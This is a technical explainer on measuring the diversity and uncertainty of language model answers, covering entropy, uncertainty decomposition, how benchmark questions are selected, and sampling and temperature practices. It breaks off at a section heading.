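# Measuring answer diversity and uncertainty in language models

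## What is being measured: variety, uncertainty and error

A large language model is a computer program that picks up statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to generate new text. It can answer factual questions, but its answer to the same question may vary. Asked ten times, it may give one answer every time, one answer six times and another four, or ten answers with little in common. *Answer diversity* is how widely a model's answers to one question vary. *Model uncertainty* is how unsure the model is of its answer. Researchers measure both largely because wrong answers from these models tend to read as smoothly as right ones, and either measure might help warn a reader who has no answer key. Neither is the same as error, though the three are easy to confuse.

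### How one question comes to have many answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it takes the text so far and assigns a score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. A separate procedure, the decoder, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model scores the whole vocabulary again, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

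The random draw is where most of the variety enters. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The scores stay put and only the temperature changes:

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
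| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

In this example, the decoder picks the most likely token about 64 times in 100 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature raises that to 87, and doubling it lowers it to 45, but the ranking of the tokens never changes. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a special case and always takes the top token ("greedy" decoding). The output then no longer shows how likely that token was, because a token with probability 0.51 and one with probability 0.99 would both appear on every run.

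Each token drawn becomes part of the model's input for the next one, so one early draw can change the rest of an answer. This also holds for "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the reasoning, whether visible or hidden, is itself a sequence of tokens, so two runs can reach different conclusions without any random search inside the model.

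The probability of a string is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.8 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the answer has probability 0.4. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ strings of twenty tokens, too many to compute the probability of each one, so researchers ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears.

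Measures of answer diversity and uncertainty are meant to describe the *answer distribution*, the probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer to one question under fixed settings. Changing the temperature, rewording the prompt or updating the model produces a new distribution, so the claim that "the model is split on this question" is incomplete unless it specifies the settings.

### Entropy: one number for spread

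The usual summary of an answer distribution is its entropy, a measure that goes back to Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. The following examples use ten answers and, for now, treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. If all ten agree, one answer has p = 1, and since log 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, each has p = 0.5, and H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = 0.69. A nine-to-one split gives 0.33. If all ten differ, the entropy is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

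Those figures use the natural logarithm, so their unit is the nat. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and the five-five split comes to exactly 1 bit. Shannon's example of a device that can store one bit was a relay, a switch with two stable positions. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Papers use both units, often without making clear which, so it is worth checking before comparing numbers.

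For the table above, the formula gives an entropy of 0.48 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.96 at temperature 1 and 1.24 at temperature 2, even though the scores are identical in all three rows. If two models' entropies are measured at different temperatures, the difference between them could easily be due to the temperatures rather than the models.

Measuring diversity or uncertainty also requires deciding what counts as one answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but they are different strings, so entropy over exact strings rises when a model alternates between them. The sensible unit is the *answer category*, a group of differently worded answers that mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced entropy over such categories under the name semantic entropy.

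### The same spread can have different causes

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the answers, so it stays the same whichever answer is correct. The same entropy can therefore occur in very different situations, three of which are common.

A model can give different answers to the same request and all of them can be right. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) uses the request "Write about a famous physicist". If three attempts produce Einstein, Curie and Feynman, none of them is an error. The paper treats variety here as a virtue, because a model that always returns Einstein narrows what its users see.

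A model's answers can all agree and still be wrong. If its training text contains far more repetitions than corrections of the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, ten requests might produce ten confident confirmations and an entropy of zero. Students can show the same pattern on multiple-choice tests. According to *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026), a weak student whose wrong answers scatter evenly over the options is guessing, while one whose wrong answers cluster on a single option is making a consistent error.

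Answers can also vary because the model lacks the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The three physicists and the three birthdays have the same entropy, 1.10 nats. One set is entirely right and the other entirely wrong.

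When asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to define a *confabulation*, an answer that is wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the decoder's random draws). The paper separates confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. Measuring the spread of a model's answers can sometimes expose confabulations, but it is very unlikely to expose consistent errors because the model keeps giving the same answer.

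### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians have older terms for two of these causes. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the thing being predicted, and more information does not remove it. The standard example, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies to language models, is a fair coin, where extra training data cannot improve on a 50% forecast for heads. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more information reduces it. Uncertainty about the birthday is epistemic, because putting the date in the prompt should stop the guessing.

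For factual questions, aleatoric uncertainty usually means that the question is open or ambiguous. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of asking when the first Harry Potter movie came out. The date depends on the country, which the question doesn't specify. Other prompts, such as a request for a poem, are clear but have many valid answers.

One way to make the split exact comes from Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*. They compare the model's distribution P with P\*, the distribution of an ideal model that has no gaps in its knowledge, and define total uncertainty as

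−Σ P\* ln P = H(P\*) + KL(P\* ‖ P)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the ideal distribution, the spread that would remain even with perfect knowledge. That is the aleatoric part. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P\* ln(P\*/P), which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they part. That is the epistemic part. Their definition applies to one token at a time, so take a question whose answer is a single token, A or B, and work it out in nats:

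| Situation | Ideal (A, B) | Model (A, B) | Model's own entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers valid | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Only A valid, model split | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Only A valid, model nearly always gives B | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 | 4.61 |

The model behaves identically in the first two rows, so an observer needs knowledge of the question to tell which row applies. In the third row, the epistemic part is by far the largest of the three, while the model's entropy is close to zero. "Uncertainty" in this formal sense therefore includes being confidently wrong, which is not what most people mean by being unsure. P\* is unknown for any real question, as Bakman and colleagues acknowledge, so in practice everyone works with approximations.

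The distinction is also contested. Kirchhof and colleagues show that published definitions contradict each other even on toy problems. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one on which an event is certain and one on which it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means how many remain. They add that the boundary moves once a model can ask a question back. The Harry Potter ambiguity, for example, looks irreducible until the model asks "in which country?". *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models, though a useful foundation. That seems about right. The terms are good labels for why answers vary, but it would be a mistake to expect to measure the two amounts from a set of answers.

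### The measurement has an uncertainty of its own

Besides the model's own uncertainty, discussed so far, whoever measures it is uncertain how closely a sample of answers matches the model's true probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Ten requests will produce an exact five-five split only about a quarter of the time, and six-four and seven-three splits are common. If the model instead gives one of the two answers with probability 0.9, ten requests will all return that answer about 35% of the time, and the observed entropy will then be zero although the true entropy is 0.33 nats.

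More requests reduce this statistical error but don't change the model's uncertainty, which is a property of its answer distribution. For example, a thousand requests could establish precisely that a model's answers are evenly split.

### Two levels of sampling

A study has two sources of statistical error because the researcher samples some of the questions that could be asked, then samples some of the possible answers to each one.

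Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets this out for scores such as the share of right answers. He supposes that the questions in a test are random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Write x for the average score that a model would get on a given question over endless repeats, and σ² for the variance of single scores around that average. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance of the overall average is

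[Var(x) + E(σ²) / K] / n

Var(x) reflects differences in difficulty between questions. E(σ²), the average of σ² over questions, reflects variation in the model's answers to the same question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls Var(x) data noise and E(σ²) prediction noise.

K, the number of answers per question, divides only the E(σ²) term. In one of Miller's examples, answers score 0 or 1 and question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Increasing K without limit would remove two thirds of the variance, and only adding questions can reduce the remaining third. For the same reason, twenty questions with fifty answers each are not equivalent to a thousand independent observations.

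Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop the answers from varying. In a true-or-false version of the same example, greedy decoding rounds every question's average score to 0 or 1. This removes the prediction noise but raises Var(x), which repeating the questions cannot reduce, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then exactly what one answer per question gave at temperature 1. Changing the temperature also means that the study measures the model at a different setting.

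Which noise matters depends on the claim. A claim about only these particular questions needs to account for prediction noise alone, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions the authorities publish in advance. A claim about how a model handles factual questions in general must also account for data noise. Miller's formula assumes that the questions were drawn at random, which is not the case when a researcher picks twenty because they seem interesting. The formula still gives an error bar, but it is unclear what population that error bar describes.

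## Choosing the questions

The spread of a model's answers depends on the question as well as the model. A model that knows the Royalists fought for Charles I should give one answer to "Which side fought for Charles I in the English Civil War?" It may alternate between two right answers when asked to "Name one side in the English Civil War", and its answers to "Which side fought for him?" could refer to almost any war. The model's knowledge is the same in each case, but its average entropy would very likely be higher over a hundred questions like the second than over a hundred like the first.

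*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) uses 539 matched triplets of questions to isolate this effect. GPT-5 rewrote questions into a single-answer form, a "name one" form and an ambiguous form, and people checked the results. The three models tested got 65–69% of the single-answer questions and 71–77% of the "name one" questions right, so the two forms were about equally hard, but the best method for telling right answers from wrong ones differed between them. On single-answer questions, the best method combined agreement among repeated answers with token probabilities. On "name one" questions, token probabilities alone could do better, because repeated answers can disagree and all be right. When all three forms were pooled, methods that use only agreement often performed best, so a study's ranking of uncertainty methods depends partly on the questions it uses.

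### Specified or not, finite or not

Kirsten and colleagues sort questions by two properties. A question is *specified* if it has enough detail to settle what counts as a valid answer, and *underspecified* if something important is missing. Its answer set is *finite* if someone could write out the valid answers, at least approximately, and *infinite* if one can only group them into kinds, such as proof strategies or themes. Their examples are:

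| | Finite answer set | Infinite answer set |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" | "Write a poem about AI" |
| Underspecified | "Which continent is the most diverse?" | "Why do people lie?" |

Specified questions with a finite set of right answers include those with exactly one and those with several, such as "Name a continent", which has seven. Anyone measuring spread therefore needs to divide this category further. The boundaries between categories are also debatable. Kirsten and colleagues class prompts about "a well-known chemist" as underspecified, whereas Goloburda and colleagues treat a request for any animal that lives in the desert as well specified. The label matters little as long as a study states which answers it will accept.

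Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 random queries from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. It labelled 288 as having several valid answers and 89 as having infinitely many, together 75% of the queries. It also labelled more than 75% as underspecified.

These figures are probably too high. The researchers told GPT-4o that it was an expert in "open-ended user queries" and defined a single-answer query as one on which everyone surveyed would likely agree, which tests consensus more than validity. They also kept only queries of 15 to 100 characters, which excluded the longer prompts in which people explain what they want. But even if the true share were half as large, a benchmark of only single-answer questions would leave out a lot of what people ask.

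### Sets with one right answer

Most research on model uncertainty nevertheless uses single-answer questions, for a good mathematical reason. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, as in the previous section. If only one answer is right, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. High entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a probability near 1, so the epistemic part must be large.

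If a question has only one correct answer, varied answers are a sound sign that the model doesn't know it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model does know it, because a model can also repeat the same wrong answer. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model has been right when its answers agreed.

TriviaQA is a large set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts, such as "Marie Curie's country of birth?" In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) considered it too easy for the models of the time. When a model makes few errors, an uncertainty measure has few to detect. TriviaQA is also not purely a single-answer set. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) ran a classifier over four popular question sets and found 15.9% of TriviaQA underspecified, the lowest share of the four. The highest was 53.4%,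 in FRAMES.

HotpotQA's questions need more than one fact, as in "In which country was the director of *Jaws* born?" A model can get any of these facts wrong, and the spread of its final answers does not show which. The dataset also includes paragraphs of background text. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) used that text, and *Who is the richest club in the championship?* left it out. Two papers could therefore both report entropy "on HotpotQA" when one measures spread in answers read from the text and the other measures spread in answers recalled from memory.

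SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues made at OpenAI, comes closest to the ideal. Each of its 4,326 questions must have "a single, indisputable answer". "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" doesn't qualify, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the writer had to ask "which city" or "which company". A second person answered every question independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. After a third person answered 1,000 of them, the researchers estimated that about 3% were still flawed, most often because the question was ambiguous or sources contradicted each other. Spread in a model's answers to SimpleQA therefore mostly reflects missing knowledge. The set can't be used to test how a model behaves when several answers are acceptable.

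On any set of questions with single right answers, the spread of a model's answers doesn't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Such errors are far more common on some sets than on others. TruthfulQA collects questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on it from five answers per question and found averages of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, was 0.58, where guessing would give 0.5. The same method would score higher on a set with fewer misconceptions.

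### Sets with several right answers

AmbigQA takes real search queries and lists the answers under each reasonable reading. One of its questions is about the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite for continental crust and mafic rock for oceanic crust. A model that alternates between the two answers might have both facts, or it might be guessing between two rocks it associates with the word "crust".

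Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested six uncertainty measures and found that the measures predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. On highly ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar whether semantic entropy was low or high. Adding information about ambiguity improved the predictions even on TriviaQA. People also find ambiguous questions harder to mark. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, had two people judge the same model's answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on the ambiguous part of AmbigQA.

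Little spread in a model's answers doesn't show that a question is clear. Goloburda and colleagues found that when a question was ambiguous, models mostly picked an arbitrary reading and answered it with apparent confidence. This fits a result from *MAQA* (2024), a set of questions that call for several answers. Moving from single-answer to multi-answer questions lowered AUROC much more on MAQA than on AmbigQA. *MAQA* attributes this to the fact that most AmbigQA questions still call for one answer, even if there is doubt about which.

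The version of BioASQ that McCabe and colleagues used has 4,719 biomedical questions, each with 1 to 15 reference answers. They compared a model's answer with every reference and kept the best score. Under that rule, a model can give a different correct answer every time, so spread can come from knowing many correct answers or from not knowing any. The number of references may also overstate the number of answer categories, since two references may mean the same thing.

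"Name one" prompts make it clear that several answers are acceptable, so some spread is normal, and a lack of spread suggests that the model has a narrow habit rather than that it has made an error. Judging how much spread there should be requires an ideal distribution, which Tomov and colleagues estimated from how often the relevant facts occur together in text. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" they counted 31 occurrences for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives an ideal entropy of 1.1 nats. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 0.63 nats. Existing uncertainty measures did little better than chance when judged against these ideals.

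That result depends on accepting text frequency as the ideal, which is questionable. A model that always replies "Elsa" never makes a mistake, yet by this standard its epistemic uncertainty is infinite, because it gives "Anna" a probability of zero. Their more general proof, which doesn't need the text counts, shows that no formula using only the model's answer distribution can reliably separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

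### Questions chosen because models fail them

SimpleQA has another rule that matters for uncertainty. While writing a question, the trainer saw four OpenAI models' answers and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the researchers replaced one with GPT-3.5 to allow slightly easier questions.

A hypothetical case shows what such a filter can do. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions and a single model supplies all four answers, each drawn independently:

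| Model's answers to the question | Candidates | Entropy (nats) | Chance of passing | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time, one wrong answer otherwise | 600 | 0.20 | 19% | 111 |
| One wrong answer 95% of the time, another otherwise | 100 | 0.20 | 100% | 100 |
| Right half the time, one wrong answer otherwise | 300 | 0.69 | 94% | 281 |

Before filtering, the model is right 81% of the time on the low-entropy questions and 50% of the time on the high-entropy ones, so high entropy is a useful warning. After filtering, it is right 50% of the time on both. The AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.50, although the model is the same, because the filter removes most of the questions that the model confidently gets right and keeps all those that it confidently gets wrong.

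With the proportions in this example, filtering the questions removes the signal completely, but on the real SimpleQA the signal survived. Wei and colleagues asked models each question 100 times at temperature 1. For every model, the more often its most frequent answer came up, the more likely that answer was to be right. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal. The signal may be weaker than on unfiltered questions, but measuring the loss would require the questions that the trainers rejected.

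Wei and colleagues also worried that their question set was hard only for OpenAI's models, so they tried it on Anthropic's Claude models of the time. The best of these got 29% right, against 38% for GPT-4o, which suggests that the questions were hard in general. This comparison is better evidence about accuracy than about uncertainty, particularly as this Claude model declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%.

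Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied filtering more systematically, using 18 models in turn to remove easy items from four sets of inference and commonsense questions. Stronger filters lowered scores broadly, especially for models with the same base as the filter, and made the ranking of models unstable. Filtering also kept too many items on which human annotators disagreed. That last finding is the most troubling for uncertainty research, because a "hard" set may partly consist of disputed questions, and the spread of answers then reflects the dispute. The models are old and the tasks don't test factual recall, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size today.

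Newer sets have kept the practice in modified form. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 recall questions that none of five open-weight models answered correctly. Using models outside the evaluation avoids singling out any model under test, but the set still under-represents easy facts that all models get right with confidence.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, unclear questions and conflicting sources, but they also favoured keeping questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those it attempted, was 55.1 on the original set. It rose to 58.4 after the cleaning, then fell to 55.6 when the researchers dropped 73 more questions for being too easy, which left it close to the original score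 even though the questions were quite different.

Differences like these may help explain why uncertainty results from one question set often don't hold on another. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models' stated confidence matched their accuracy well on two older benchmarks, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but poorly on SimpleQA and two others. The way the questions were selected could be one cause, but the sets also differ in difficulty, and a model that gets nearly everything right has little opportunity to be overconfident.

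### POTATO, a small curated set

McCabe and colleagues wanted questions with many right answers, so they made a set called POTATO (Plethora Of accepTable cATegOries). They repeatedly prompted GPT-4-turbo for ten questions "from diverse topic areas". The prompt specified that each question should request one answer but have exactly N possible answers, with N between 1 and 50. One person then counted the valid answer categories for each question, discarded questions with only one, and removed duplicates, which left 131 questions.

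GPT-4-turbo did not keep to the requested numbers. One question asks for a piece of classical music by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred. Questions in the set have up to 722 valid answers, and a single question with that many adds about 5.5 to the average over the whole set.

The researchers then collected 100 answers to each question from GPT-4o-mini, and a person sorted them into categories. Each question now had two counts, the number of possible categories and the number the model produced. The correlation between these counts was low from question to question, although they looked related over the set as a whole. McCabe and colleagues describe the distribution of observed counts as "generally dominated by" that of possible counts, meaning that for most values of k, fewer questions had more than k observed categories than had more than k possible ones.

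These two findings are compatible. For example, three questions might have 4, 10 and 40 valid answers. One model produces 2, 3 and 4 categories, and another produces 4, 3 and 2. The first model's variety rises with the number of valid answers and the second's falls, but a summary of the whole set can't distinguish them because their observed counts have the same distribution, with an average of 3.

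An average over POTATO is therefore a poor guide to any one of its questions. Dividing the number of different answers observed by the number possible doesn't correct for an unusual mix of questions, because it assumes that the two rise together. Also, a hundred answers can't cover more than 14% of 722 possibilities. Comparing two models on the same questions is safer, but which model looks more varied might still depend on the mix. Results for each question, or at least for groups of questions with similar numbers of valid answers, would be more informative than one average.

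### Problems that more questions would not solve

Adding questions reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a bias in how the questions were obtained. Ten thousand more questions from the POTATO prompt would give a very precise average for the kind of question GPT-4-turbo writes in response to that prompt, but it is unclear whether that average would apply to any other kind.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* starts from a definable source, questions that reflect the interests of many users, but then favours the least frequent topics and filters for difficulty. SimpleQA depended more on what its writers chose to ask. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions in it about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Dates make up 32.8% of its answers, so a model that is unusually bad at dates would seem more uncertain about facts in general than it is.

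If a model writes the questions, its own knowledge probably shapes them, because it can most easily ask about subjects that its training text covers well. In POTATO, GPT-4o-mini answered questions written by a model from the same company. This may have made the questions easier for it, but that is untested. Questions from a person or an unrelated model would provide a check.

Counting valid answers also biases the choice of questions towards topics that are easy to list, such as continents. One POTATO question asks for a programming language designed by Microsoft, and McCabe and colleagues had to leave it out of their comparison because they didn't know how many such languages exist. Even with careful wording, the count can depend on a judgment, such as whether the first movement of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is a separate "piece".

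Reference lists are often badly incomplete. Kirsten and colleagues report that Wikipedia has 12 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, while the mathematical literature contains at least 200. A model that produced six of Wikipedia's proofs would cover half of one list and at most 3% of the other. Researchers who mark answers against such a list will also count some right answers as wrong because the list omits them. This penalizes models with varied answers most and makes spread look like a better sign of error than it is. Ilia and Aziz argue that in open-ended language tasks no reference set can contain all the acceptable responses.

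Finally, a test question and its answer may leak into a model's training data. This is different from the model having seen the underlying fact, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* deliberately makes likely by requiring that Wikipedia support every answer. A model that has memorised the question may give the same right answer every time, which looks like secure knowledge even if a small change of wording would make its answers vary. *The FACTS Leaderboard* keeps half of its recall questions private for comparison. Researchers who write their own small set can do something similar by leaving some questions unpublished and rewording the rest.

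### What to record before collecting answers

Most of these problems are manageable if readers can see the choices behind a question set. It helps to write them down before seeing any answers, when there is no temptation to drop a question because it spoils the result:

- The population that the questions represent. If there isn't one, the claim should cover only these questions.
- Who or what wrote each question, with the full prompt and model version if a model did.
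- Every rule for removing questions and how many each rule removed. The rejected questions are worth keeping, along with the names of any models that took part in the selection.
- Whether each question is specified, and whether its answer set is finite. For questions with several right answers, the list of valid answers needs a source and a date.
- Whether the model gets background text or web search, and how to count refusals and requests for clarification.
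- Which questions are public, and since when.
- How to combine the results, including whether every question has equal weight and which types to report separately.

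## Collecting repeated answers

To estimate an answer distribution, a researcher asks the model the same question several times and holds everything constant except the decoder's random draws:

1. Start a new conversation for every answer. In a continuing chat the model can read its earlier answers, so the new one is not independent of them.
2. Send exactly the same text each time, including any system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message).
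3. Fix the number of answers per question in advance. Stopping early on questions whose answers seem to agree makes those questions look more settled than they are.
4. State the temperature in the request. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that default temperatures differ between providers and may change over time.
5. Record the exact model name, the provider, the date and all other settings, and save every raw reply, including failures.

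Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often models give each answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. When the request was to name a gemstone, 30% of the answers were diamond and 27% were sapphire. When Parikh asked 44 models for "a precious stone" instead, 88% were diamond.

The date mattered less, at least over one summer. Parikh compared the July answers of 41 models with their answers in September and October. The pooled answers from the two periods differed about as much as two random halves of the same data would, and the top answer changed for 2 of 31 prompts. A single model's answers could still have changed without noticeably affecting the pooled results.

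*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) has a good example of a settings record. For each model, it lists the exact name sent to the provider, the service, the collection date, temperature, seed, token limit and reasoning setting. It also marks which settings the researchers left at the provider's default. They requested a different seed for each of their 15 calls, which is sensible because reusing one seed could return copies of the same answer, and these would look like agreement. The providers didn't guarantee identical output for identical seeds, so recording the seed doesn't replace saving the replies.

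### Ten answers at temperature 1, and one more

A common method is to sample ten answers at temperature 1 to measure spread, and an eleventh at a low temperature, such as 0.1, to stand in for the model's best answer. The judge marks only the eleventh. If it marked one of the ten instead, the result would depend partly on chance, since a model that is right 70% of the time would be marked wrong on 30% of draws.

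Kuhn and colleagues require the answers used to estimate entropy to be sampled from the model's own distribution. Temperature 1 meets this requirement because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, as long as no other setting alters them. Top-p sampling often alters them by discarding the least likely tokens.

A temperature of 0.1 raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the tenth power, so a 60–40 split becomes about 98–2. This favours the most likely token at each step, but the resulting answer may not be the most likely one overall. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model begins a name with "John" 60% of the time and "Mary" 40%. Four surnames are equally likely after "John", but only one ever follows "Mary". Each full name beginning with "John" then has a probability of 15%, and the one beginning with "Mary" has 40%. The low-temperature answer will nearly always begin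 with "John", although the most common answer at temperature 1 begins with "Mary", so it is worth reporting how often the eleventh answer differs from the most frequent of the ten. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using the majority answer itself.

Raising the temperature above 1 makes answers more varied, but it doesn't reliably make their spread a better predictor of error. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho (2025) computed semantic entropy from 16 answers per question at temperatures 1 and 2. At the higher temperature, AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, but rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for the older OPT-6.7B on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

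### Settings that have no effect

A researcher who requests a temperature of 0.1 may not get it. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. But OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, accepts the setting for Opus 4.7 and silently ignores it.

In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, the "temperature zero" answers from OpenAI's reasoning models came from default sampling. OpenAI rejects direct requests that set the temperature of these models, but the gateway used in the study dropped the setting and let the requests through. Moonshot AI says the temperature of its Kimi K2.6 model cannot be changed.

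Such cases are common. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of 205 models ignored the temperature. When Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, 47 of 105 routes to a model, including those to every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, showed no clear drop in variety. This second count may be somewhat too high because the test looks for a fall in the number of different answers, and some models' answers varied so little to begin with that a fall would be hard to detect. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averaged 1.2 different answers in eight attempts.

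If the temperature setting has no effect, the eleventh answer is another ordinary draw, and the majority answer is the better one to mark. A quick check is to ask a few questions on which the model is known to vary, ten times each at temperature 0 and ten times each at temperature 1. A similar spread of answers at both temperatures suggests that the provider is ignoring the setting.

Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and they may run it differently. *API-TAIL* (2026) examined 36 OpenRouter endpoints for two such models. Ten endpoints ran the weights at very low numerical precision, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. Using the same host for every request avoids mixing several answer distributions under one model name, which could happen if a gateway chooses the host each time.

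### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models add another setting to record, often called effort, which controls how much the model writes before answering. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that users can't turn reasoning off on that model and that its default effort is medium, down from high on Opus 5. Switching a script from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would therefore also change the effort if the script relies on the default.

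Reasoning can change a model's answers even to trivial requests. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off. With reasoning at its usual setting, 22 gave answers closer to those of other models than they did with it off.

The variation in a reasoning model's answers may arise well before the model gives its answer. *The Origins of Stochasticity* points out that variation in the reasoning can also stay hidden, because different lines of reasoning sometimes reach the same answer. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, looked for the places where the outcome changes. They took one written solution to each of 100 multiple-choice questions, cut it off at successive points, and had the model finish it 200 times from each point. The distribution of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, then jumped at a few "forking points", sometimes after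 a single token. Much of the apparent fluctuation elsewhere was sampling noise, which shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of continuations. They tested only two models, each with 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the pattern holds for larger models or open-ended questions.

Each repeat should therefore include a complete new run of reasoning. If a researcher keeps one finished piece of reasoning and asks only for the final answer again, the reasoning can't vary, and the answers will probably agree far more than those from independent runs would. *TrAC* (2026) uses this method to test whether an answer fits the reasoning before it. In its illustrative example, the reasoning ends at x − 2 = 8 and the model answers 8. Asked again from the same reasoning, it answers 10. This can catch a slip in the last step, but it can't show how often the model would have reasoned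 differently.

Complete runs take a lot of compute, and agreement among them may be less informative than agreement among quick answers. Del and colleagues collected ten runs per question from three reasoning models, allowing up to 60,000 tokens per run. When they compared long and short reasoning on one of these models with matched token budgets, agreement was markedly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones under long reasoning. They suggest that this may be because a single long run already considers and rejects several candidate answers, so the final answer doesn't reflect some of the model's uncertainty. Most of their tasks were multiple-choice, which also limits how much answers can vary.

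Long reasoning can also make a run fail, because the model may reach its token limit before it answers. If this happens more on hard questions, leaving out the failed runs would make the model look more certain than it is. The results for each question should therefore include the number of failed runs.

### The output format can change the answer

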